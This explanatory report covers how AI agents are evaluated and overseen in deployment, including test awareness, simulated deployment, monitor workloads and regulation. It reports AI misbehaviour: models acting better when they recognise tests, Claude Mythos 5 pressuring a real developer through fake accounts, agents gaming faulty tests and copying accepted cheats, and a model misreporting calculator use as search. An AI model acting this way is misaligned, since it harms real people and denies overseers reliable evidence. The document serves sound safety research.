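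Researchers can estimate how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour by editing its reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which removing passages where a model recognised a test increased its covert behaviour. Inserting such passages into other transcripts decreased covert behaviour. This is good evidence that awareness can cause better behaviour, though deleting the written passage may not remove the underlying awareness.

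A model may also suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The previous limit was about six minutes. Counting how often a model mentions being tested is therefore likely to become a less reliable measure of whether it is aware of the test.

Models' awareness that they are being tested has already limited what outside testers can conclude. The LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research saw so much of this awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that the models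 behaved well because they recognised the test.

### When a model wrongly thinks that nothing is real

A model can also behave worse because it suspects it is being tested. In the summer of 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

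In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation for AISI. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its belief that nothing was real therefore can't fully explain or excuse the attacks. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model reasons that the setting is simulated.

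Newer Claude models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models recognising that they were being tested. This matters for release decisions because an improvement from training should carry over to live use, while one from test awareness might not.

### Tests built from real use

One way to make tests harder to recognise is to build them from real sessions. OpenAI calls its version Deployment Simulation and explains it in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It works as follows:

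1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying information.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count the known kinds.
5. After release, measure real traffic in the same way and compare it with the forecast.

Models had trouble recognising simulated traffic as a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated traffic as a test, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and almost 100% of traditional tests such as SWE-bench.

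The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compared the simulation's forecasts with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Among 13 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12, and the existing tests for 7. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7.

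The simulation did less well against the assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it was closer to the actual rate than this assumption on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. But it was closer on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half, which are the cases that matter most when deciding whether to release a model.

A simulation can reveal a new behaviour and still give a badly wrong estimate of how common it will be. The simulation's worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. An audit of simulated traffic would have revealed the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1. Yet for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

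Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on things that change. If a company replays last month's payroll sessions against the live database, the agent might pay people twice. OpenAI instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only access to some systems. OpenAI used 120,000 internal sessions to preview how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent. When the imitating model had this information, a model did little better than chance at telling simulated sessions from real ones.

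The payroll company could use the same approach, with the advantage of knowing which of last month's corrections employees later disputed. But the simulation covers only the agent's next turn, so it may miss problems that develop over several exchanges. OpenAI also doesn't expect it to measure behaviour rarer than once in 200,000 messages, so tests designed to provoke rare and serious failures are still needed.

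Testers outside the company usually lack the data because, as OpenAI notes, privacy generally prevents AI developers from sharing users' conversations. When OpenAI tried using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, its forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### When users and surroundings change

Any test built from past sessions becomes less accurate as new sessions drift away from them. Suppose the payroll agent fails on 0.1% of ordinary questions and 2% of tax questions. If tax questions make up 5% of sessions, the agent has about 20 bad sessions a month. If they rise to 30% at the end of the tax year, it has 67 bad sessions a month.

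A company can correct for this kind of drift without running new tests by multiplying each category's failure rate by its current share of sessions. This doesn't work if the questions within a category become harder. New tax rules might raise the failure rate on tax questions from 2% to 10%, and the old tests would not detect the increase.

Williams and colleagues measured how much changes in users' messages contribute to forecasting errors. They compared GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour when replying to conversations from the time of GPT-5.2 and to conversations from its own time. The largest difference was about 2.5-fold, and sampling the most recent conversations helped reduce it. Most of the larger errors occurred because the simulation did not fully reproduce the live system. This suggests that a company should first check that its test environment matches the real one, although a payroll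 agent could face more abrupt changes than ChatGPT.

The information that an agent looks up can drift too. In InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026), a panel of practitioners named semantic drift and embedding drift among the problems of running agents. Semantic drift is a change in what words or data mean, such as a payroll department starting to count parental leave as "paid leave". Embedding drift is a change in embeddings, the lists of numbers that search software uses to compare texts by meaning. It may cause an agent to retrieve the wrong policy, even if the agent then follows that policy correctly.

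Agents can also change within a single session. In OpenAI's case, the models became worse at remembering instructions as their work went on, so a score from the first 20 steps may not describe the agent at step 500.

### How cheating spreads between agents

An agent's surroundings include other agents, whose behaviour can quickly change how it acts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy a particular test. An agent could honestly submit a correct solution and fail, report the fault, or cheat by making the faulty test pass.

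Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. One accepted example had most of the effect:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
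| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Even without an example to follow, 33% of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 44% cheated.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy an accepted cheat partly because it seems permitted and partly because it shows them how. A rejection removes the permission, but they can still copy the code. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before the cheat was accepted, but when they came after, 82% of agents still cheated.

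In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. However, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem, so the cheating didn't always last.

The results vary greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. All the tasks were programming problems that an honest agent couldn't pass, so the 94% isn't an estimate for ordinary office work.

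Similar things have happened outside Vaid's experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking there for good technique found fraudulent proofs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that bad behaviour seems to have spread among the OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July, but says it is unclear how strong the effect was, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

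### Why testing each agent alone can't bound the group

A test of a single agent measures how often it misbehaves when no other agent influences it. The behaviour of a group also depends on how each agent responds to the others, which the test does not measure.

Suppose two kinds of agent each cheat 1% of the time when working alone. The first kind ignores what other agents do, while the second cheats 94% of the time after seeing cheating. A company runs 100 agents of one kind for two rounds with a shared record. With either kind, there is a 63% chance that at least one agent cheats in the first round (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In the second round, an average of about 60 agents cheat if they are the second kind, compared with one if they are the first. Both kinds get the same score in solo tests, and running more of those tests would only measure the 1% rate more precisely.

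Small differences in how readily agents copy one another can have large effects. If six neighbours see each cheat and each has a 10% chance of copying it, one cheat leads to an average of 0.6 more, and the spread dies out after about 2.5 cheats in total. If the chance is 20%, each cheat leads to an average of 1.2 more, so the number tends to grow until nearly all agents have seen one.

Groups of agents can also cause harm without any agent breaking a rule. Suppose a payroll agent and a leave agent both notice that an employee is owed a day's pay, and each corrects it. Both have done what their tests reward, but the employee is paid twice. With ten different agents, there are 45 pairs to test for such conflicts, and 1,013 combinations of two or more.

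Testing whole groups is expensive. Agents that share a record aren't independent, so one run with 100 agents counts as one trial of the group. Ruling out a group failure rate above 1 in 100 takes about 300 such runs without a failure. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per agent, these runs would cost about $55,000, enough for 30,000 tests of single agents.

Vaid proposes a less demanding improvement, which is to let agents see other agents' graded work during tests. The payroll company could plant a rule violation in the shared record, mark it as accepted and count how many agents copy it. This measures how agents respond to each other's graded work, which solo tests leave out, but only for the violations that testers think to plant.

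The company can also reduce the influence directly. Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that it give honest agents a way to warn the others before then. Correcting the record afterwards is less effective. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might work better, but Vaid hasn't tested that. Separate records would prevent this kind of copying altogether, but the agents could no longer build on one another's work.

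## Whether people can review what the monitors flag

A monitor that detects cheating among agents helps only if someone acts on what it flags. Every safeguard covered so far relies on people at some point, but only part of the work those people do grows with the number of sessions.

### Which work grows with use

| What people do | What makes the work grow |
|---|---|
| Write the criteria | New rules, new kinds of request, new kinds of failure |
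| Label examples | New versions of the agent or judge, and the precision the company wants |
| Approve actions | Sessions, multiplied by the risky actions in each |
| Investigate alerts | Sessions, multiplied by the share the monitor flags |
| Decide to pause an agent | Serious incidents |

The payroll department can label a sample of 250 sessions in 42 hours, at ten minutes per session, and learn roughly as much about a million sessions as about 10,000. Approval time, however, grows with the number of sessions. If one session in ten changes pay or bank details, and a clerk needs a minute to approve each change, approvals take 17 hours for 10,000 sessions a month and 1,700 hours for a million.

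Decisions to pause an agent are rare but can be slow, as in OpenAI's September incident, when the work ran for two and a half hours.

People can also do some of the oversight before the agent starts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits in advance and planned tasks with the agent, as well as watching it work and reviewing the results. A limit can apply to every later session, whereas planning takes time in each one.

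*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than people can review. The paper warns that this can happen unnoticed, long before anything fails.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a month and one in 1,000 goes badly. The monitor flags 90% of the bad sessions and 1% of the rest.

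- Real alerts: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
- False alarms: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990
- Total: 10,890 alerts, of which 8% are real

Reviewing the alerts at ten minutes each takes about 1,800 hours, which is full-time work for 15 people if each can spend 120 hours a month on alerts. Another 100 bad sessions raise no alert.

In general, the share of alerts that are real is

- b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of sessions that are bad, r the recall and f the false positive rate. When b is small, false alarms make up nearly all the work, so a safer agent barely reduces it. If only one session in 10,000 went badly, the monitor would still raise 10,089 alerts, and reviewers would read 112 of them for each real one. For half the alerts to be real at the original failure rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

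A team that is slightly too small keeps falling further behind. If it can handle 9,000 alerts a month, the backlog grows by 1,890 a month. After five months, a new alert waits more than a month for review, by which time the payroll company has paid the wrong account again.

### What a second screening stage costs

A second automated stage can remove most of the false alarms before people see them. In the first two rows below, this stage passes on 90% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones. The last two rows use the error rates that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's fast filter, alone and followed by reasoning. Anthropic measured these rates on single actions, so applying them to whole sessions is only illustrative.

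| Screening | Real alerts | False alarms | Share real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 1,815 |
| Two stages | 810 | 999 | 45% | 302 |
| Anthropic's filter alone | 934 | 84,915 | 1% | 14,308 |
| Anthropic's filter, then reasoning | 830 | 3,996 | 17% | 804 |

In the first example, the second stage loses 90 real incidents and saves about 1,500 hours, or one extra missed incident for every 17 hours saved. That looks like a poor trade if each incident is a stolen salary and people recognise every real alert they read. But if they recognise only a share h, they find 900h incidents with one stage and 810h with two. Adding the second stage therefore helps them find more incidents overall if the shorter queue raises h by more than a ninth, for instance from 70% to 80%.

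OpenAI's own reviewers saw far fewer alerts than this. IT Brief Australia reports that the company's monitor read tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. No alert reached the highest severity level. If there were 20 million sessions, the monitor raised one alert per 20,000. People could easily review that many alerts, which would take about 167 hours at ten minutes each. However, nobody outside OpenAI knows how many bad sessions fell below the alert threshold, so the small workload could reflect well-behaved agents, a precise monitor or a high threshold.

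### How companies review agents now

Most companies with agents in use still rely on people to check them, according to *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They surveyed practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate a deployed agent, 74% used human review, 52% used LLM judges and 39% used both. The interviewed teams that used judges sent experts the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

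Those teams could rely on people partly because their agents did little on their own. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in. With a stop every ten steps, a 200-step session would stop about 20 times. The sample is small, comes largely from the researchers' networks and is a year old, so current agents may well run for longer.

People also approve fewer actions individually as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each action to watching and stepping in, and argues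 that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters.

The interruptions are weak evidence that users would stop a harmful action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People were also less involved in harder work on Anthropic's public API, where they had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

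### Approving actions one at a time

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. That doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one command in 1,000 were dangerous. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Claude Code's automated judge blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Testers refused about 17% of them early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

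The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than on their own projects, but they also knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the judge. Users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so the difference may not be entirely due to the judge.

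Many users avoid approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved everything in advance. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

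A payroll company could avoid the second problem by showing its clerks the effect of each action. A clerk can judge "send this employee's wages to a new account, opened today" much better than "update record 48213". The company could also ask for approval only when an action appears irreversible. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of tool calls on its API appeared irreversible, so a typical 200-step session would need one or two approvals.

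Users do push back on larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of single actions. Some of these rejections are probably a matter of taste, since a user can dislike a safe plan, but they show that people don't approve everything by reflex.

### Reviewing finished work

An alert gives the reviewer a reason to look for a problem. Without an alert, people often miss errors and feel sure that the work is right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the tasks where they left the defect unfixed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

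Skill in the subject helped participants fix defects, but experience with agents did not. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, although each group had only six or seven people. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on the repair, but the gap suggests that halving the time for each alert to save money could cause reviewers to miss more defects.

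A visible failure made people more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious error, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small and the tasks varied in difficulty. Two thirds of the tasks contained some kind of defect, so people may be less alert in ordinary work, where defects are rarer.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analysed 11,429 GitHub reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. Between the first and second half of their reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments per review fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approvals of human code in the same projects declined over the period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

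Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers who find fewer problems have less to write. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that it may have improved. The typical wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, possibly because the queue was growing.

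### When more review finds less

If reviewers get worse as their queue grows, sending them more cases can let more harm through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this with 125 agent actions and a reviewer who made no mistakes on the first 25. Each further review lowered the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When software sent the reviewer only the 64% it rated riskiest, the share fell to 42%, even though some dangerous actions were never reviewed.

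This result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it doesn't show what the limit is for real people. Anthropic's testers got worse over a session, but they started at 17%, not 100%. A company would have to measure its own reviewers to find their limit.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage also accumulates over months, because people who hand their work to agents lose the skills they need to check it. They recommend rotating reviewers, separating the roles of user and overseer, and planting errors for reviewers to find. Planted errors also measure recall. If a company mixes 100 known bad sessions into the month's alerts and reviewers recognise 70, their recall is 70%, give or take 9 points. Reading the 100 planted sessions takes 17 hours.

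### Whether AI reviewers should replace people

The case for handing most review to AI rests on accuracy as well as cost. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated judge blocked 800 dangerous commands that a person had approved, while people refused only six that the judge had allowed. The judge's performance also stayed level as sessions got longer. When OpenAI had AI judges search conversations in which the user's mood had worsened, the judges found some misbehaviour that users seemed unable to notice.

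The main objection is that AI reviewers may share the blind spots of the agents they check. The simplest case is an agent reviewing its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found that they often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in the conversation as their own. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's planted instructions. Just telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so a company can avoid much of this bias by showing the action to the reviewer in a new conversation.

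The benefit of using a different model is harder to evaluate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models come from the same developer and when they are more accurate. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people.

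Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much it helps to pair models from different families. They had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims, and also read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. On one such reading, cross-family pairing lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. On another reading, that share rose slightly.

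The reason is that shared errors also depend on how often each reviewer is wrong. For two reviewers of the same bad sessions, the share that both miss is

- p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each misses and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the first reviewer is a model that misses 20% of bad sessions. The table compares possible second reviewers, using Gorbett and colleagues' correlations for the models and assuming that a person's errors are independent of the model's.

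| Second reviewer | Bad sessions that both miss |
|---|---|
| Model from the same family, misses 20% | 9.8% |
| Model from another family, misses 20% | 8.2% |
| Better model from the same family, misses 15% | 8.1% |
| Person who misses 20% | 4% |
| Person who misses 60% | 12% |
| Person who misses 86% | 17% |

An attentive person is by far the best second reviewer, but an inattentive one is worse than a model from another family. A person has to catch about 59% of bad sessions to match that model. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 39% of hidden defects, and Anthropic's testers refused 14% of dangerous commands. The dispute therefore depends on whether a company can give its reviewers few enough cases, and enough time and skill, to reach that 59%.

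People may also tend to miss the same commands as the model. Anthropic's judge missed 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers would have refused about 16 of those if their errors had been unrelated to the judge's, but they refused six, so some commands were apparently hard for both. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, points out that the judge could miss a command that fetches a routine-looking package which steals data. A person reading only the command would probably approve it too. Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't work, but he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

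A company can find some of the models' shared errors without asking people to read the sessions. Gorbett and colleagues do this by giving both models a claim and its opposite. For example, the payroll company could ask whether the agent confirmed the employee's identity before changing the account, and separately whether it failed to. If both models answer yes to both questions, each has made at least one error. In the tests of written answers, this method revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. It can't reveal errors where both models consistently give the same wrong answer.

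The companies selling automated review still want people to handle the most serious decisions. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a monitor that can stop a conversation by itself, but advises keeping human approval for consequential actions. It also warns that a flag means the agent's actions need review, not that the agent did anything wrong.

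People can also check the AI reviewers by reading a random sample of the sessions the reviewers passed. To show that no more than 200 bad sessions remain among a million, people would have to read about 15,000 sessions without finding a bad one. That would take 2,500 hours, longer than reading every alert from the single-stage monitor. Testing the reviewers with planted failures takes far less reading but covers only known kinds of failure.

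## What laws and standards ask for, and who can verify the results

Most companies aren't required to have people read thousands of sessions to check their AI reviewers. Lawmakers have begun to require monitoring after release, but specialists haven't agreed how to do it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, documented this gap in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, report AI 800-4, March 2026).

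### What NIST found

CAISI began with 23 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. CAISI then expanded the set to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme and identified six kinds of monitoring.

| Kind of monitoring | What it might ask about the payroll agent |
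|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still calculate pay correctly? |
| Operational | Does it stay available on payday? |
| Human factors | Do employees understand why their pay changed? |
| Security | Can a planted instruction redirect someone's wages? |
| Compliance | Does the company keep the records the law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Do agents like this one leave people better off? |

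Participants also described five obstacles common to all six:

- Methods and tools: there are few trusted standards, and what to measure depends on the use.
- Visibility: companies share little information and often can't see inside the models they use.
- Pace of change: vendors release new features faster than people can adapt the monitoring.
- Incentives: competition rewards speed, and reporting an incident can expose a company to legal claims.
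- Resources: monitoring costs money, and qualified staff are hard to hire.

The report's main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still "nascent". One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others wanted agreed baselines, thresholds that would trigger a review, and a plan for responding when a monitor detects something odd. Participants mostly asked how to measure functionality, whereas with compliance they asked what to measure.

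These are experts' opinions, gathered in spring 2025, and Rao and colleagues did not test any monitoring method. Companies have since built much more elaborate systems, such as OpenAI's four layers. But OpenAI designed those for its own agents, and a payroll company can't adopt them as a standard.

### Setting a limit before agreeing how to measure

Suppose a law allows a monitor to flag at most 1% of an agent's sessions. Two companies run the same payroll agent, and at each company 50 of every 10,000 sessions go badly.

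| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's recall | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Monitor's false positive rate | 3% | 0.5% |
| Sessions flagged | 339 (3.4%) | 70 (0.7%) |
| Real incidents among them | 40 | 20 |

Any legal limit on the number of incidents a company's monitor finds rewards companies for having a worse monitor, unless the law also sets a standard for the monitor. Suppose two companies have the same number of incidents, but Company A's monitor finds twice as many as Company B's. Company A could then break the law while Company B complies. Counting only confirmed incidents doesn't fix this, because Company A would still have twice as many.

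Workshop participants pointed out that AI companies have little incentive to look for harm if nobody requires it, so the methods may mature slowly if lawmakers wait for them. A detailed standard may soon be outdated, though. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who warn that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this by starting with requirements that don't depend on an agreed threshold. They can require a company to keep its traces, record which version ran, report serious incidents, and publish its monitor's recall, false positive rate and coverage. Company B would then have to disclose that its monitor misses 60% of bad sessions.

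### What current rules require

The EU AI Act sets the most detailed duties across a system's whole lifecycle. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used to recruit, promote or dismiss people. A payroll agent that only corrects records may not count as high-risk.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 to delay them, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to show compliance were late. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

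Separate duties for general-purpose models, which developers can adapt to many tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under the Act, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to fall into this category. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice.

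Singapore published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It is aimed at organisations that deploy agents.

| Stage | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU code, systemic-risk models | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Manage risk throughout the lifecycle | Assess risk at points set in advance | Limit the agent's tools, data and autonomy |
| Testing | Test against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Evaluate the model, normally with outside evaluators too | Test task completion, rule-following and use of tools |
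| Release | Assess conformity and state the system's accuracy | Decide whether the risk is acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office | Release gradually |
| Live use | Monitor, keep logs and report serious incidents | Monitor and report serious incidents | Monitor, with human approval at important points |
| Change | Repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial change | Update the assessment and report | – |
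| Retirement | Keep technical documents for ten years after the system goes on the market | Keep records | – |

The United States has no comparable federal duty. In February 2026, CAISI started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports voluntary industry standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. New York has passed a similar law.

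### A duty to test and a duty to succeed

A company can meet a duty to test even if its agent scores badly, as long as it runs the test and records the result. A duty to reach a required result would forbid the company from using that agent. Most of the duties in the table are duties to test, monitor or report.

The EU AI Act sets requirements for results but gives no figures. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout its lifecycle, and the risk that remains after safeguards must be "acceptable". The provider (the company that develops the system) chooses the metrics and thresholds.

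If a provider sets a threshold of 90% correctness for an agent that changes bank details, and the agent scores 91%, the provider has met its own threshold. A regulator could still argue that 90% isn't appropriate for this task, but the law sets no number to support that argument. The EU code similarly lets model developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself. Authorities can inspect the documents later and order a system off the market. The code goes further for the largest models and calls for independent outside evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

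Liability law applies after a harm has occurred. If the payroll agent sends wages to a thief, a court can ask whether the company took reasonable care, whatever the agent scored in tests. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from such claims. Keeping companies liable matters more while test methods are immature, because if passing a weak test were a legal defence, companies would have a reason to keep the test weak.

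Amodei and Mowshowitz also agree that liability isn't enough on its own. It mostly applies after harm has occurred, and a court would still need evidence of what the agent did.

### Three companies with parts of the record

That evidence is usually spread across several companies. One develops the model, another builds the payroll agent around it, and a third uses the agent to pay its staff.

| Company | What it can usually see | What it usually lacks |
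|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, safety tests, the model's internal activity | Whether a payment was right |
| Agent builder | Instructions, tools, test results, traces if it hosts the agent | How the developer trained the model; customers' payroll records |
| Employer | Payroll records, employees' complaints | Training data; failures at other employers |

Suppose 50 employers use the same agent, each with 10,000 sessions a month, and an update introduces a fault that corrupts one session in 10,000. Each employer has an average of one corrupted session a month. In a given month, about 37% have none and another 37% have exactly one, which looks like an isolated mistake. If employers notice half of these errors and report half of those they notice, the builder hears of about 12 cases a month, which should be enough to look for a common cause.

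Privacy law and contracts can prevent companies from making these reports. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing. Removing names isn't always enough, because timestamps and details of what an agent did can identify the person it served. In payroll, a log showing the date and unusual size of a payment could easily reveal who received it.

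Companies can share totals instead of traces, but totals contain less detail. A builder who learns that an agent made three wrong payments in November knows that something is wrong, but not that the agent confuses employees with the same surname. The company could instead keep the trace, run a diagnostic that the builder sends, and share only the result.

Even the employer's record may be incomplete. Workshop participants mentioned staff who use AI services through personal accounts, which the company's monitoring doesn't cover.

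The EU AI Act divides duties among organisations much as knowledge of the system is divided. The provider must collect and analyse data on how its system performs in use. Much of that data has to come from the "deployer", the organisation using the system. The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, tell the provider about risks and keep logs for at least six months. Model developers must give documentation to companies that build on their models. But a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can legally become its provider. An employer that rebuilt such an agent could take on the duty to manage its risks without having seen how the developer trained the model.

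### What METR could see and publish at Anthropic

An outside evaluator could in principle bring these parts together, or at least check one company's account of its own part. The value of such an evaluation depends on what the evaluator can see, who pays for the work and who decides what to publish. The most revealing recent case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It covers the pace of Anthropic's research rather than how an agent behaves in live use, but an evaluator of agents would face the same limits.

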